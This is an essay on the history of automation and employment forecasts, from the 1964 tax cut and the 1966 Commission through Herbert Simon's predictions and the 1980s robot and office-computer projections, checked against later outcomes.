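The two sides made opposing forecasts about a large tax cut, which Congress passed in early 1964. In his *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower* (1963), Heller told senators that the cut would bring unemployment down to 4% by itself. By Killingsworth's account, the Council also predicted that the groups and places with the most unemployment would gain the most. Killingsworth expected the cut to create few jobs for unskilled people, and to run into shortages of skilled labour and rising prices before unemployment reached 4%.

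Heller's forecast was clearly the better one over 1964 and 1965. Unemployment was 5.4% when the tax cut passed, about 5% at the end of 1964 and 4.1% at the end of 1965, when consumer prices were rising by only about 2% a year. During 1965 the unemployment rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates.

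### The evidence of the 1966 Commission

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Unemployment had fallen from about 5.0% when Johnson signed the law creating the Commission to 3.8% when it reported (Conversable Economist, 2014). Only two of its fourteen members, Solow and the chairman, Howard Bowen, were economists. The others included Bell, the heads of several technology companies, and Reuther, who had received Wiener's warning sixteen years earlier.

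The members rejected the idea that the country was about to produce so much that jobs would become obsolete. They looked first at output per hour in the private economy, which had grown by 2% a year between 1909 and 1947 and by 3.2% a year since. Much of the acceleration came from farming, and without it growth had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. When Bell made a similar argument in The New York Review of Books, Donald Michael, a social scientist who had popularised the word "cybernation", replied that productivity is a poor measure of technological change. Bell agreed that the measure was crude. But it is the right one for a forecast about jobs, because machines can reduce the need for labour across the economy only by raising output per hour.

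The Commission explained unemployment by comparing the growth of output with the combined growth of productivity and the labour force, less any fall in working hours. It expected productivity across the economy to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell by perhaps 0.3%. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by 2.4% a year, and an extra 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment steady over that period.

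This sum alone cannot show which quantity is to blame, because someone who thought productivity had grown too fast could use the same figures. The Commission acknowledged this, and chose to blame demand because governments could raise it without making the country poorer. Unemployment fell after the tax cut even though productivity kept growing, which was stronger evidence for blaming demand.

The members also explained why unemployment was so high among people with little schooling. They pictured workers in a queue, with those most attractive to employers at the front. When demand is weak, employers stop hiring before they reach the back, and they use diplomas to choose among applicants even for jobs that do not require one. Automation may determine which workers lose their jobs, but how far down the queue employers hire depends on total demand. This explanation fits the 1965 figures well,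 although it also implies that people at the back are always the first to suffer in a slump.

To forecast which technologies would matter, the Commission asked outside researchers how long inventions take to spread. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early 20th century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries. He estimated that first use came about 14 years after invention, and that half the firms in an industry had adopted the innovation one to 15 years after that. The Commission concluded from these small samples that most discoveries likely to have a large effect by 1975 were already in commercial development. Bell had made a stronger claim in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, writing that no technology not already in use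 would have a substantial effect before 1975, and that no technology still unknown would be important before 1985.

Bell's forecast for 1975 proved accurate. Mainframe computers, numerically controlled machine tools and container ships were all in use by 1965 and spread over the next ten years. The forecast for 1985 is harder to judge. Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971, and by 1985 it was in cars, factory controls and millions of personal computers. But the microprocessor was a development of the integrated circuit, which engineers already knew in 1965, and its effect on national productivity was still small that year.

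A Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which together had almost half of all civilian jobs, reached a similar conclusion. It found no likely use for computers within ten years in 16 of the industries, and expected another six to use them only in their offices. The study underestimated how widely offices would adopt computers, but it was right that computers would not soon run most factories. The Government of Canada (1979) later observed, similarly, that Michael had compressed into a short period changes that in practice take much longer.

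Some technologists avoided this mistake. John Diebold, the consultant who did most to popularise the word "automation", denied that computers would quickly spread through the whole economy and complained that alarmists relied on anecdotes. Herbert Simon, who made far bolder forecasts than Diebold about what computers would do, also rejected the alarm about jobs.

### Leontief's horses

The best-known criticism of the Commission came from another economist, Wassily Leontief of Harvard, who had developed the standard method for tracing how industries depend on one another. In his review of the report, published in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he asked readers to imagine a commission on the employment of horses, appointed in 1907. It would have seen decades of growth in the number of horses and in the oats each one ate, and would have forecast that both would keep growing.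 The United States had about 20 million working horses in 1910. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced most of them, and no amount of government spending could have kept them in work.

Leontief argued that higher demand helps workers only while employers need workers to meet it. If machines could do more and more tasks better and more cheaply, extra spending would go to machines, and the important question would be how to divide income between workers and the owners of capital. Demand for human labour grew strongly in the 1960s, which does not support his argument but does not refute it either, because he gave no date. Congress had asked the Commission only about the next ten years, and the Commission's assumption that people would remain necessary was correct for that period.

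Leontief also asked how a government could stop rising wages and prices from absorbing the benefit of a deficit. He thought the "new economics" of Heller and Solow offered no way to do this, and the problem became the main difficulty for their policy in the 1970s.

### The forecasts and the record to 1975

The Bureau of Labor Statistics prepared job projections for the Commission that were conditional on the government keeping unemployment at 3% in 1975. People who were alarmed about automation made fewer exact predictions. Their clearest figure for factory jobs comes from Seligman, whose writing is reprinted in Harry's Place's *From the Vaults*. In early 1965 he cited a Labor Department estimate that advanced technology would eliminate 200,000 manufacturing jobs a year by 1972.

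| Measure | Triple Revolution signers | 1966 Commission | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Harder to reduce each year from 5.5% | Policy can reduce it; 3% assumed for 1975 | 3.5% in 1969, 8.5% in 1975 |
| Private jobs outside farming | No significant growth | From 48.6 million in 1964 to 61.1 million in 1975 | About 62 million in 1975 |
| Growth in output per hour | Above the 3.5% a year of 1961–63 | Not much above 2.8% a year | About 2% a year, 1965–75 |
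| Factory jobs | Down 200,000 a year (Seligman's figure) | From 17.3 million in 1964 to 19.7 million in 1975 | 20.1 million in 1973, 18.3 million in 1975 |

The claim about private jobs was the alarmed side's worst error. Private employers added more than 13 million jobs in eleven years, even though 1975 was the worst year for unemployment since the Depression. Factory employment rose by about 2 million between 1963 and 1972. Seligman's figure may have counted only the jobs machines would eliminate, without subtracting new ones, and so could have been accurate, but he used it to argue that automation destroys jobs overall. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, he also argued that mature industries such as cars and steel could not expand their sales enough to rehire the workers they had displaced. Union economists complained that the car industry had made as many cars in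 1963 as in 1955 with 17% fewer workers. But car sales soon rose, and Detroit's unemployment fell below the national average.

The Commission was very accurate about jobs but badly underestimated unemployment, because the labour force grew faster than the projections implied, as more women looked for work, and because a deep recession followed the 1973 oil crisis. Bell had written that full employment was "no problem, without war, in any modern economy" whose government used its fiscal powers. By 1975 the United States had both 8.5% unemployment and 9% inflation, which made it much harder to treat higher spending as an easy remedy.

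This failure does not show that the people who blamed machines were right. If automation had caused the unemployment of the mid-1970s, output per hour should have been rising unusually fast. Instead, productivity growth fell from about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 to little more than 1% between 1973 and 1979. Neither side had expected a slowdown, and the Commission thought a moderate acceleration was more likely.

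### Tax cuts and the Vietnam War

Unemployment kept falling after 1965 and reached 3.3% in early 1969, on the figures published at the time. Many economists treated this as proof that Heller had been right. Killingsworth disagreed, and tried to calculate how much of the fall of 2.1 percentage points had other causes:

- The military draft, and the young men who enrolled in college during the war, accounted for 0.9 points.
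- Expanded job programmes, together with a decision in 1965 to count their participants as employed, accounted for 0.5 points.
- A change in the official definitions in 1967 accounted for 0.2 points.

These add up to 1.6 points, or about three quarters of the total. He concluded that unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9% without them.

The timing weakens this conclusion. Unemployment had fallen by 1.3 points by the end of 1965. The 1967 change of definition came too late to explain any of that fall, and most of the growth in the armed forces also came later. Even if job programmes had contributed their full 0.5 points by then, a fall of 0.8 points would remain, which is more than the half point Killingsworth attributed to all other causes over five years. The tax cut probably achieved much of what Heller promised, though perhaps not all of it.

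After 1965 the Vietnam War reduced unemployment in two ways. The draft removed men from the labour market, which is not evidence that higher spending creates jobs, but military orders added to demand. Killingsworth noted that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries. He treated this as a reason not to credit the tax cut, but it supports the broader theory that employers will hire less-skilled workers when they have enough orders. Bell pointed out that West Germany, Japan, France and several other countries had kept full employment for ten years without a war, while modernising their factories.

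The demand side was right about the cause of unemployment in the early 1960s but too confident in its ability to manage demand. *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, a revisionist history, quotes the economist Charles McLure's 1972 verdict that from mid-1965 fiscal policy "failed miserably to live up to its advance billing". Inflation passed 5% in 1969. Martin and Killingsworth had been wrong to expect trouble before unemployment reached 4%, but serious inflation did follow once unemployment fell below that level.

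### Black workers, unskilled workers and declining towns

The warnings described particular groups much more accurately than they forecast the whole economy. "The Triple Revolution" stated that automation hit Black Americans hardest and predicted that their unemployment would not fall substantially. In 1964 the unemployment rate for nonwhite workers was 9.8%, about twice the rate for whites. It fell to 6.4% in 1969, so the forecast was wrong for the boom, but in 1975 the rate was almost 14%, still nearly twice the white rate.

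Farm technology had contributed to this. Between 1947 and 1964, output per hour on farms grew by 5.7% a year while total output grew by only 1.4%, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Mechanical cotton pickers and other machines pushed many Black families out of the rural South. They reached the cities when semi-skilled factory jobs were becoming scarcer, and employers there often refused to hire them. The Commission described this history in detail and calculated that if nonwhite workers kept only their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If they continued to move into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times the national rate. The actual ratio was about 1.6, so Black workers entered growing occupations faster than the Commission had feared.

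Killingsworth's case is strongest for men with little education. Their employment fell between 1965 and 1969 even though the economy was booming and their unemployment rate was low. This was partly because older men with little schooling were retiring and better-educated young men were taking their place. But some of the less-educated men may have given up looking for work, a possibility that Heller's side paid little attention to.

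Mining towns suffered more lasting damage. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and miners in Appalachia had specialised skills and few other employers nearby. Mechanisation caused only part of the decline, because customers were also switching to oil and gas. Solow found that regional differences had not widened, but a single town can collapse with little effect on the figures for a whole region.

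The Commission took such cases seriously and recommended measures similar to some in the Triple Revolution memorandum. It proposed 500,000 public jobs for people whom employers would not hire, help for families who wanted to leave declining areas, and a study of a guaranteed minimum income. Reuther and four other members still complained that the report lacked urgency.

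## Herbert Simon's forecasts as engineer and as economist

Herbert Simon, who rejected the alarm about automation in the 1960s, also made some of the period's boldest forecasts about what computers would do. He and the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote one of the first artificial intelligence programs in the mid-1950s and shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Simon won the Nobel prize in economics three years later. He based his forecasts about machines on his own research and his forecasts about jobs and incomes on economic theory. Comparing the two sets of forecasts avoids a problem with comparing the two professions, whose members may differ in ability and knowledge as well as in method.

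### Four forecasts for 1967

In a lecture of 1957, written with Newell and printed early in 1958, Simon listed four things that would happen within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the list:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
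- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". The Logic Theorist, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs in elementary logic. Another program had learned to tell two printed characters apart, one designed small electric motors, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon extrapolated from these first results and from the speed of research.

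Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the lecture. Three years earlier, Simon had told an interviewer that he had been off "by a factor of four" and that the job would take 40 years (Stewart, 1994, *Herbert A. Simon*). He explained that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. More work would probably not have been enough. Simon and Newell's chess program imitated the way people pick out a few promising moves, whereas Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, on hardware that nobody could have built in 1967.

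Simon told Stewart that the other three forecasts had come true on time, apart from a possible quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. But he had relaxed the terms of two of them. He now described the theorem only as "significant", dropping the requirement that it be new, and the music only had to be "of aesthetic interest". Simon had played recordings of computer compositions to several professional musicians without saying what the pieces were, and the musicians had found them interesting. By that standard, the music forecast was already true when he made it, since he had mentioned in the 1957 lecture that a competent judge found the music of a computer at the University of Illinois "aesthetically interesting".

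The theorem forecast came true about three decades late. In the 1960s a program working with human guidance found a minor new result in algebra, but the first clear success came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s. AI systems have since proved much more famous results. The psychology forecast has not come true, although many psychologists now use computer models. Simon nevertheless described the list in a 1998 email as a "highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make the same predictions again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

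### Any work a person can do

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates it to 1956, but *This week in The History of AI* traces it to Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He included that text in *The Shape of Automation* in 1965, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985, depending on the edition.

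In another 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation (quoted in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). He added that he would be surprised if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but he thought that eyes, hands and legs would take much longer to replace.

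All of these deadlines passed without such machines. Simon did not lower his expectations as the dates approached. In 1983 he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, according to *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983).

The forecast has still not come true as of December 2026, though it is much closer than in 1985. AI systems now do a great deal of expert mental work, including most of the programming at some leading AI companies. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. Physical work is further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at simulated tasks. Simon was wrong by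 at least four decades about when machines would do all human work, but right that thinking would be easier to automate than seeing and moving.

### Comparative advantage

Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. He expected computers to take over much of the work of thinking, but still expected people to stay employed. He reconciled these views through comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do the work at which it is relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything.

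In an example Langlois quotes, Simon supposed that a computer was 1,000 times as fast as a bookkeeper at arithmetic and 100 times as fast as a stenographer at taking dictation. As long as computer time is scarce, a firm gains most by using it for arithmetic, where each hour saves 1,000 hours of human work instead of 100, and leaving the dictation to people. Simon therefore expected the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees to fall and the number of stenographers to rise, even though the computer was better at both jobs.

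Comparative advantage explains why people would still have useful work to do, but it does not guarantee them a decent wage. If a computer can do 100 hours of a stenographer's dictation in one hour, and that hour costs $200, a firm will pay the stenographer no more than $2 an hour. If computer time falls to $20 an hour, the limit falls to 20 cents. The stenographer then needs to find other work in which the computer's advantage is smaller.

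Simon dealt with wages separately, in the first chapter of *The Shape of Automation*. Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) sets out the argument. Imagine an economy that makes one good, which people can either consume or use up as capital in making more. The price of the good is 1, and competition makes the price equal the cost:

*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

Here *w* is the wage, *a* the labour needed for one unit of output, *r* the interest rate and *b* the capital needed. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 and *r* = 10%, the wage is 0.90. If a new machine cuts the labour needed to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the wage rises to about 1.13. A machine that needed less capital would also raise the wage. The gains go to workers because competition holds down profits, saving holds down the interest rate, and the supply of labour is fixed.

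Simon recognised one exception. If the new method needs only 0.1 units of labour but 0.75 units of capital, the wage would rise to 1.75 at 10% interest. But if every firm rushes to buy machines and the shortage of capital drives interest up to 22%, the wage would fall to 0.85, slightly below where it started. Simon thought such a sharp rise in interest unlikely. In a comment on Digitopoly's article, the economist Benjamin Moll described a project with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo in which wages can fall because the supply of capital does not expand so easily.

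Simon also used this chapter to explain why horses fared so badly once machines replaced them. People breed horses only when it pays, so the number of horses falls when demand for them falls, while the number of people does not adjust in this way. This explains why the two cases differ in Simon's model, but it would be little comfort to workers if the exception came true.

### The jobs of 1985

In the 1960 essay, Simon also forecast which jobs people would hold in 1985. He expected factory and clerical workers to become a smaller share of the workforce. He thought people would keep the jobs done in unpredictable surroundings, where making conditions regular enough for a machine would cost too much. Langlois lists the main groups Simon had in mind: maintenance workers, managers, designers, people in small-scale jobs not worth automating, and people in personal services. Simon was confident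 that face-to-face service would make up a larger share of employment, but much less confident about which occupations this would involve.

The factory forecast was right. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982), the number of operatives, mostly semi-skilled machine workers, fell from 13.9 million in 1970 to 13.8 million in 1980. The Bureau had expected the number to rise to 15.4 million. Total employment grew by roughly a quarter, so the operatives' share fell from about 18% to 14%.

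The clerical forecast was too early. Clerical workers rose from about 15% of American workers in 1960 to almost 19% in 1980, because offices produced more paperwork as they bought computers. Their share fell later. The economists Levy and Murnane judged Simon "largely right" in *The New Division of Labor* (2004), partly because blue-collar and clerical jobs together had fallen from more than half of adult employment in 1970 to less than 40% by the early 2000s. But the early 2000s were nearly twenty years after Simon's date. Health care, education and other personal services did grow as he expected, although he gave no figure to check.

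Simon was right that computers would not cause mass unemployment. American employment rose from about 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985, and labour force participation also rose. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) reports that 56 million more people were in work in 1999 than in 1969, an increase of 70%. A forecast of continuous full employment would have been less accurate, because unemployment was 7.2% in 1985 and had been higher in the recession just before. Simon's theory allowed for such unemployment, since he held that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment.

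### The exchange with Heilbroner

Robert Heilbroner, an economist who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, reviewed Simon's *The Shape of Automation* in March 1966. Simon had forecast average family incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner extended the forecast at 3% a year and reached $112,000 by 2045. He argued that people would run out of things they wanted to buy well before then, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". *Automation Anxiety* (Akst 2013) quotes the review.

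That May, Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He said he had great respect for people's ability to think up reasonable ways of spending $112,000, and asked whether Heilbroner would have trouble spending $14,000. He wrote that scarcity would cause the problems of his own generation and the next. He added that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress, and that the 1966 Commission shared his optimism.

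In his reply on the same letters page, Heilbroner made a better argument than the one about overeating. He argued that workers who left farms and factories had found jobs in services partly because demand was growing there and partly because services had been slow to automate. He believed that services were about to automate too. The displaced workers would then need public jobs, shorter hours or earlier retirement, even if demand had no limit. He expected demand to reach its limit in 50 to 75 years, between 2016 and 2041.

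Over the next forty years, Simon proved much closer to right than Heilbroner. American employment in services, including government, grew from about 42 million in 1966 to 114 million in 2006, even as computers spread through offices, banks and shops. Spending has kept rising with income, and demand showed no sign of a general limit at the start of the period in which Heilbroner expected one. Heilbroner's idea has not been fully tested, however, because average incomes are still far below $112,000 in 1966 dollars. Simon's income forecasts were much too high.

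### Family incomes in 1986 and 2006

Consumer prices were 3.38 times as high in 1986 as in 1966, and 6.22 times as high in 2006. Dividing the Census Bureau's figures for average family income by these ratios converts the incomes to 1966 dollars, which Simon used in his forecasts.

| | 1986 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's forecast, in 1966 dollars | $14,000 | $28,000 |
| The forecast in that year's dollars | $47,400 | $174,200 |
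| Actual average family income | $34,900 | $77,300 |
| Actual average, in 1966 dollars | $10,300 | $12,400 |
| Actual average as a share of the forecast | 74% | 44% |

The typical family did worse than the average, which high earners pull up. Median family income, the level that half of families exceed, was about $58,400 in 2006, or $9,400 in 1966 dollars, a third of Simon's forecast. A later version of the price index, which corrects how statisticians measured housing costs before 1983, raises average family income in 2006 from 44% of the forecast to about half.

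The 3% growth rate was reasonable when Simon used it, because median family income had grown at nearly that rate since 1947. The average was about $8,400 in 1966 and would have reached about $27,400 by 2006 at 3% a year. It grew by 2.4% a year until 1973, but by only 0.7% a year from then until 2006. At the earlier pace, the 2006 average would have been about $22,000. The slowdown after 1973 therefore accounts for roughly three fifths of the shortfall, and Simon's slightly high starting rate accounts for the rest.

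Slower productivity growth accounted for much of this slowdown, but family incomes also lagged behind output. Output per person grew by about 2% a year between 1966 and 2006, twice as fast as average family income. Families shrank from about 3.7 people to 3.1, and employers paid more of their workers' compensation as health insurance, which the Census figures leave out. Akst also blames the stagnation of middle-class incomes, which explains why median income did so badly. Neither Simon's theory of wages nor the trend he extended led him to expect any of this.

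### Which links Simon got right

Simon was right about the direction of most changes in jobs and about mass unemployment, but wrong about how soon computers would gain new capabilities and about growth in incomes. He was more careful about adoption than many technologists. He wrote that the ability to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them", and held that their use would depend on relative costs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2* praise the 1960 essay's account of jobs but find it too optimistic about computers. *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*, an annotated reading list, is harsher about *The Shape of Automation*, describing Simon as wrong about the long-term impact of computerisation, "but everyone was".

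Simon's record shows that a forecaster can expect radical machines without expecting mass unemployment. It also shows that training in economics does not prevent large errors about growth, since his worst economic forecast, like his technical ones, came from extending a trend. But his results cannot show how often either method works, because one person's forecasts are not independent tests and few people have known both fields so well.

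Simon's correct forecast about employment is also weaker evidence about advanced AI than it looks. He argued that people would keep their jobs even if machines could do any work. Such machines had not arrived by 1985, so we can use that year's employment figures to test his argument only for computers that could do a small part of what people do.

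## Robots and office computers: forecasts of the 1980s

In 1981 American factories had about 5,000 industrial robots, and most typists still used typewriters. Microprocessors were making robots and office computers much cheaper just as the United States entered its deepest recession since the 1930s. Unemployment averaged 9.7% in 1982, and magazines ran cover stories about a robot revolution.

The US Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, described two ways to forecast how programmable machines would affect jobs. The engineering approach is to judge, task by task, whether equipment could do the work. The economic approach is to model how much labour and other inputs each industry needs, and how industries depend on one another. The two approaches did not correspond neatly to technologists and economists. Two economists who started from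 likely robot sales made the best forecast for factories. Two others put engineering estimates into an economic model and predicted that clerical employment would fall about twenty years earlier than it did.

### Tasks that a robot could do

In April 1981 the physicist Robert Ayres and Steven Miller, both at Carnegie Mellon University, asked companies that used robots what share of the jobs in various factory occupations a robot could do. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller 1981) reports the 16 replies, with separate estimates for robots already on sale and for a coming generation with a rudimentary sense of sight or touch. On average, the companies thought that existing robots could do 27% of welders' jobs and sensing robots 49%. For assemblers the figures were 10% and 30%. The answers varied widely, with estimates of the share of production painters that existing robots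 could replace running from 30% to 100%.

Ayres and Miller extended these averages to similar work throughout manufacturing. They estimated that existing robots could eventually replace about 1 million of the country's 8 million semi-skilled operatives, and that sensing robots could replace 3 million. They expected this to take at least twenty years. They thought it "conceivable" that by 2025 more advanced robots would replace almost all manufacturing operatives, who made up about 8% of the workforce in 1981.

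They thought the change "hardly catastrophic" for the country, because most of the operatives of 1981 would have retired or changed jobs by 2025. They expected office automation to have a more dramatic effect. They worried more about particular regions and groups of workers. Almost half of the production workers in the main metalworking industries lived in five Great Lakes states, New York and California, and nonwhite workers held 15 to 20% of operative and labouring jobs but only 11% of all jobs.

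Ayres and Miller also doubted that employers could avoid layoffs by not replacing people who left. They wrote that only 1 to 3% of metalworkers left their employers through resignation, retirement and similar causes, and they appear to have treated this as an annual rate. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics published monthly rates, averaged over the year, so there were actually roughly 16 to 26 departures a year for every 100 workers, depending on the industry. Employers could therefore have adopted robots much faster without dismissing anyone, at least while they had enough orders to keep the rest of their staff.

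### Robots that firms would buy

Some published forecasts went much further. The economist Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million factory workers, and a similar number of service workers, would probably lose their existing jobs to robots and foreign competition, many of them by the late 1980s. The forecasters Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole expected up to 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Secretary of Labor Raymond Donovan said that by 1990 engineers, technicians and other white-collar staff might make up half the workers in any factory.

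Allan and Timothy Hunt, labour economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, collected these claims and compared them with what robot makers expected to sell. They found, in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), that even the most optimistic people in the industry foresaw no more than 150,000 robots by 1990. So few robots could hardly displace millions of workers or need 1.5 million technicians to maintain them.

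The Hunts first forecast the number of robots, by industry and type of work, and then estimated the effect on jobs. They expected the total to grow from about 7,000 at the end of 1982 to between 50,000 and 100,000 in 1990. Those robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or about two per robot, with roughly a quarter of the losses in the car industry. Car makers would lose 15 to 20% of their welding jobs and 27 to 37% of their painting jobs. Making, installing and maintaining robots would create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs, more than half of them for engineers and technicians.

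To judge how fast robots might spread, the Hunts looked at numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions. These tools went on sale in the mid-1950s, and by the early 1960s many people thought they threatened machinists' jobs. Yet after 25 years only 3 to 4% of metal-cutting tools were numerically controlled. They cost $150,000 to $200,000 each, required programming skills that many firms lacked, and were worth the expense only for precise work or medium-sized batches. In a 1978 survey of small firms that seemed likely customers, more than 72% of those without the tools had never evaluated them.

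The Hunts did not expect many layoffs, because they thought normal turnover would absorb the job losses even in the car industry. They were more concerned about young people with little education, who would find fewer factories hiring. They argued that the change in skills mattered more than the number of jobs, since robots would replace semi-skilled work and create jobs that required technical training.

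### Factories in 1990 and after

American factories had roughly 40,000 robots in 1990, according to industry counts. This was below even the Hunts' lowest figure and about half of what the robot makers' trade association had predicted. Sales had slumped after 1985, when General Motors, the largest customer, cut its orders. The trade association, which was closest to the robot business, therefore made a larger error than the Hunts, though a much smaller one than the popular press.

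American factories employed 19.1 million people in 1990, slightly more than in 1982 but about 2 million fewer than at the peak of 1979. At the Hunts' rate of two jobs per robot, robots had eliminated about 80,000 jobs, or 0.4% of factory employment. White-collar staff and other nonproduction workers made up about a third of factory employment, whereas Donovan had suggested half. The number of robot technicians that Cetron and O'Toole forecast would have amounted to 37 for each robot.

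The official national economic forecast was also fairly accurate. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment to rise by up to 31% between 1978 and 1990, with unemployment of 4 to 6%. Employment rose by 24%, and unemployment in 1990 was 5.6%. In early 1989, Reason's *Will They Do Windows?* reported that robots were mostly taking unpopular jobs, such as delivering meal trays in hospitals that could not find enough staff.

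Ayres and Miller's long-range forecast has done worse. Manufacturers still employed more than 12 million people in 2025, and well over a million Americans still worked as assemblers. The country had nearly 400,000 industrial robots, ten times as many as in 1990, but most firms still found people cheaper or more adaptable for much of the work. Ayres and Miller were right that factory work would shrink and that most new jobs would arise elsewhere. But they had asked companies what robots could do, which companies could answer without considering whether the robots were worth buying. The Hunts criticized the Carnegie Mellon figures for this in 1983, objecting that they described theoretical displacement at no definite date.

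### Leontief and Duchin's model of the economy

Wassily Leontief had compared workers to horses in the 1960s. In 1982 he argued that past experience was no longer a reliable guide to the effects of automation, because machines were beginning to replace the human nervous system as well as muscle, in services as well as factories. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes the passage. He and Faye Duchin of New York University then built a detailed model of how computers would affect American jobs up to 2000. They published it as a report in 1984 and as a book in 1986.

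The model used an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its product. A car maker needs steel, for example, and a steelmaker needs coal and electricity. If *x* is the list of outputs, *A* the table of inputs per unit and *d* final demand, meaning the goods and services that end users buy, then

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Each industry's output (*x*) has to supply other industries (*Ax*) as well as end users (*d*). Solving the equation for *x* and multiplying each output by the labour required per unit gives the total number of workers. Leontief and Duchin divided these workers into 53 occupations. They also let investment depend on the growth of output, so that the model included the people who would make the new computers and robots.

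To forecast the effect of computers, they changed the entries for labour and equipment. For typists, for example, they assumed that a word processor would save 80% of the time spent typing and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. Together these assumptions cut the labour needed for a given amount of typing by 56%. They thought that about a quarter of secretaries typed all day and the rest typed for a fifth of their time, which implies a cut of about 22% for secretaries.

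Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, traced Leontief and Duchin's figure of 80% savings to an article in a trade magazine. Leontief and Duchin had cited other studies that found savings of 20% or up to 50%, but did not explain why they preferred the highest estimate. They also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work. The Hunts thought this assumption untenable, because people with word processors ask for more drafts, more form letters and more frequent reports.

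The 1984 report took its figures for final demand from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Demand grew over time but, apart from extra investment in computers, did not depend on how quickly firms automated. The report calculated that rapid automation would let the economy produce the same goods and services with 11 million (8.5%) fewer workers in 1990, and 20 million (11.7%) fewer in 2000, than the technology of 1980 would require. It also forecast that clerical workers would fall from 17.8% of all workers in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000.

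According to the publisher's description of their book, Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed the transition well. In their main scenarios, the economy needed more workers than it was likely to have. Their conclusion about unemployment was correct, but they reached it partly through another unrealistic assumption. They left out all productivity growth that did not come from computers, so their model showed the number of farmers and farm workers rising by 46% between 1982 and 1995, an increase that nobody expected and that did not happen.

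### Why fixed demand turns productivity into lost jobs

A small economy with two industries shows the problem. Suppose customers buy 100 insurance policies and each policy takes one clerk a year to administer, so the industry employs 100 clerks. New computers then halve the clerical labour per policy, but each policy now uses up 0.1 units of computer equipment, and each unit takes two workers to make.

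If customers still buy 100 policies, the insurers need 50 clerks, plus 20 workers to make 10 units of equipment. Employment falls from 100 to 70. The model correctly includes the new jobs in computer making, but 30 jobs disappear because nobody in it spends or invests the savings.

If wages are the only cost, competition lowers the price of a policy by 30%, because each one now takes 0.7 workers instead of one. The money that used to buy 100 policies now buys about 143, and making them takes 71 clerks and 29 computer workers, so total employment is 100 again. Customers could instead spend the savings on restaurant meals or travel. Total employment would then recover fully only if those industries employed as many people per dollar, as Neisser had pointed out in 1942.

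The number of clerks falls from 100 to 71 even when total employment recovers. Holding final demand fixed therefore distorts a forecast of total jobs more than a forecast of which occupations will shrink.

The Hunts had illustrated the same mistake in 1983 with real data. Factories employed 20.5 million people in 1978, and output per worker was growing by 2.1% a year. They could calculate, without any forecast about robots, that this ordinary rate of progress would eliminate 4.6 million factory jobs by 1990 if output stayed constant. The actual fall was smaller, about 1.4 million, because output grew.

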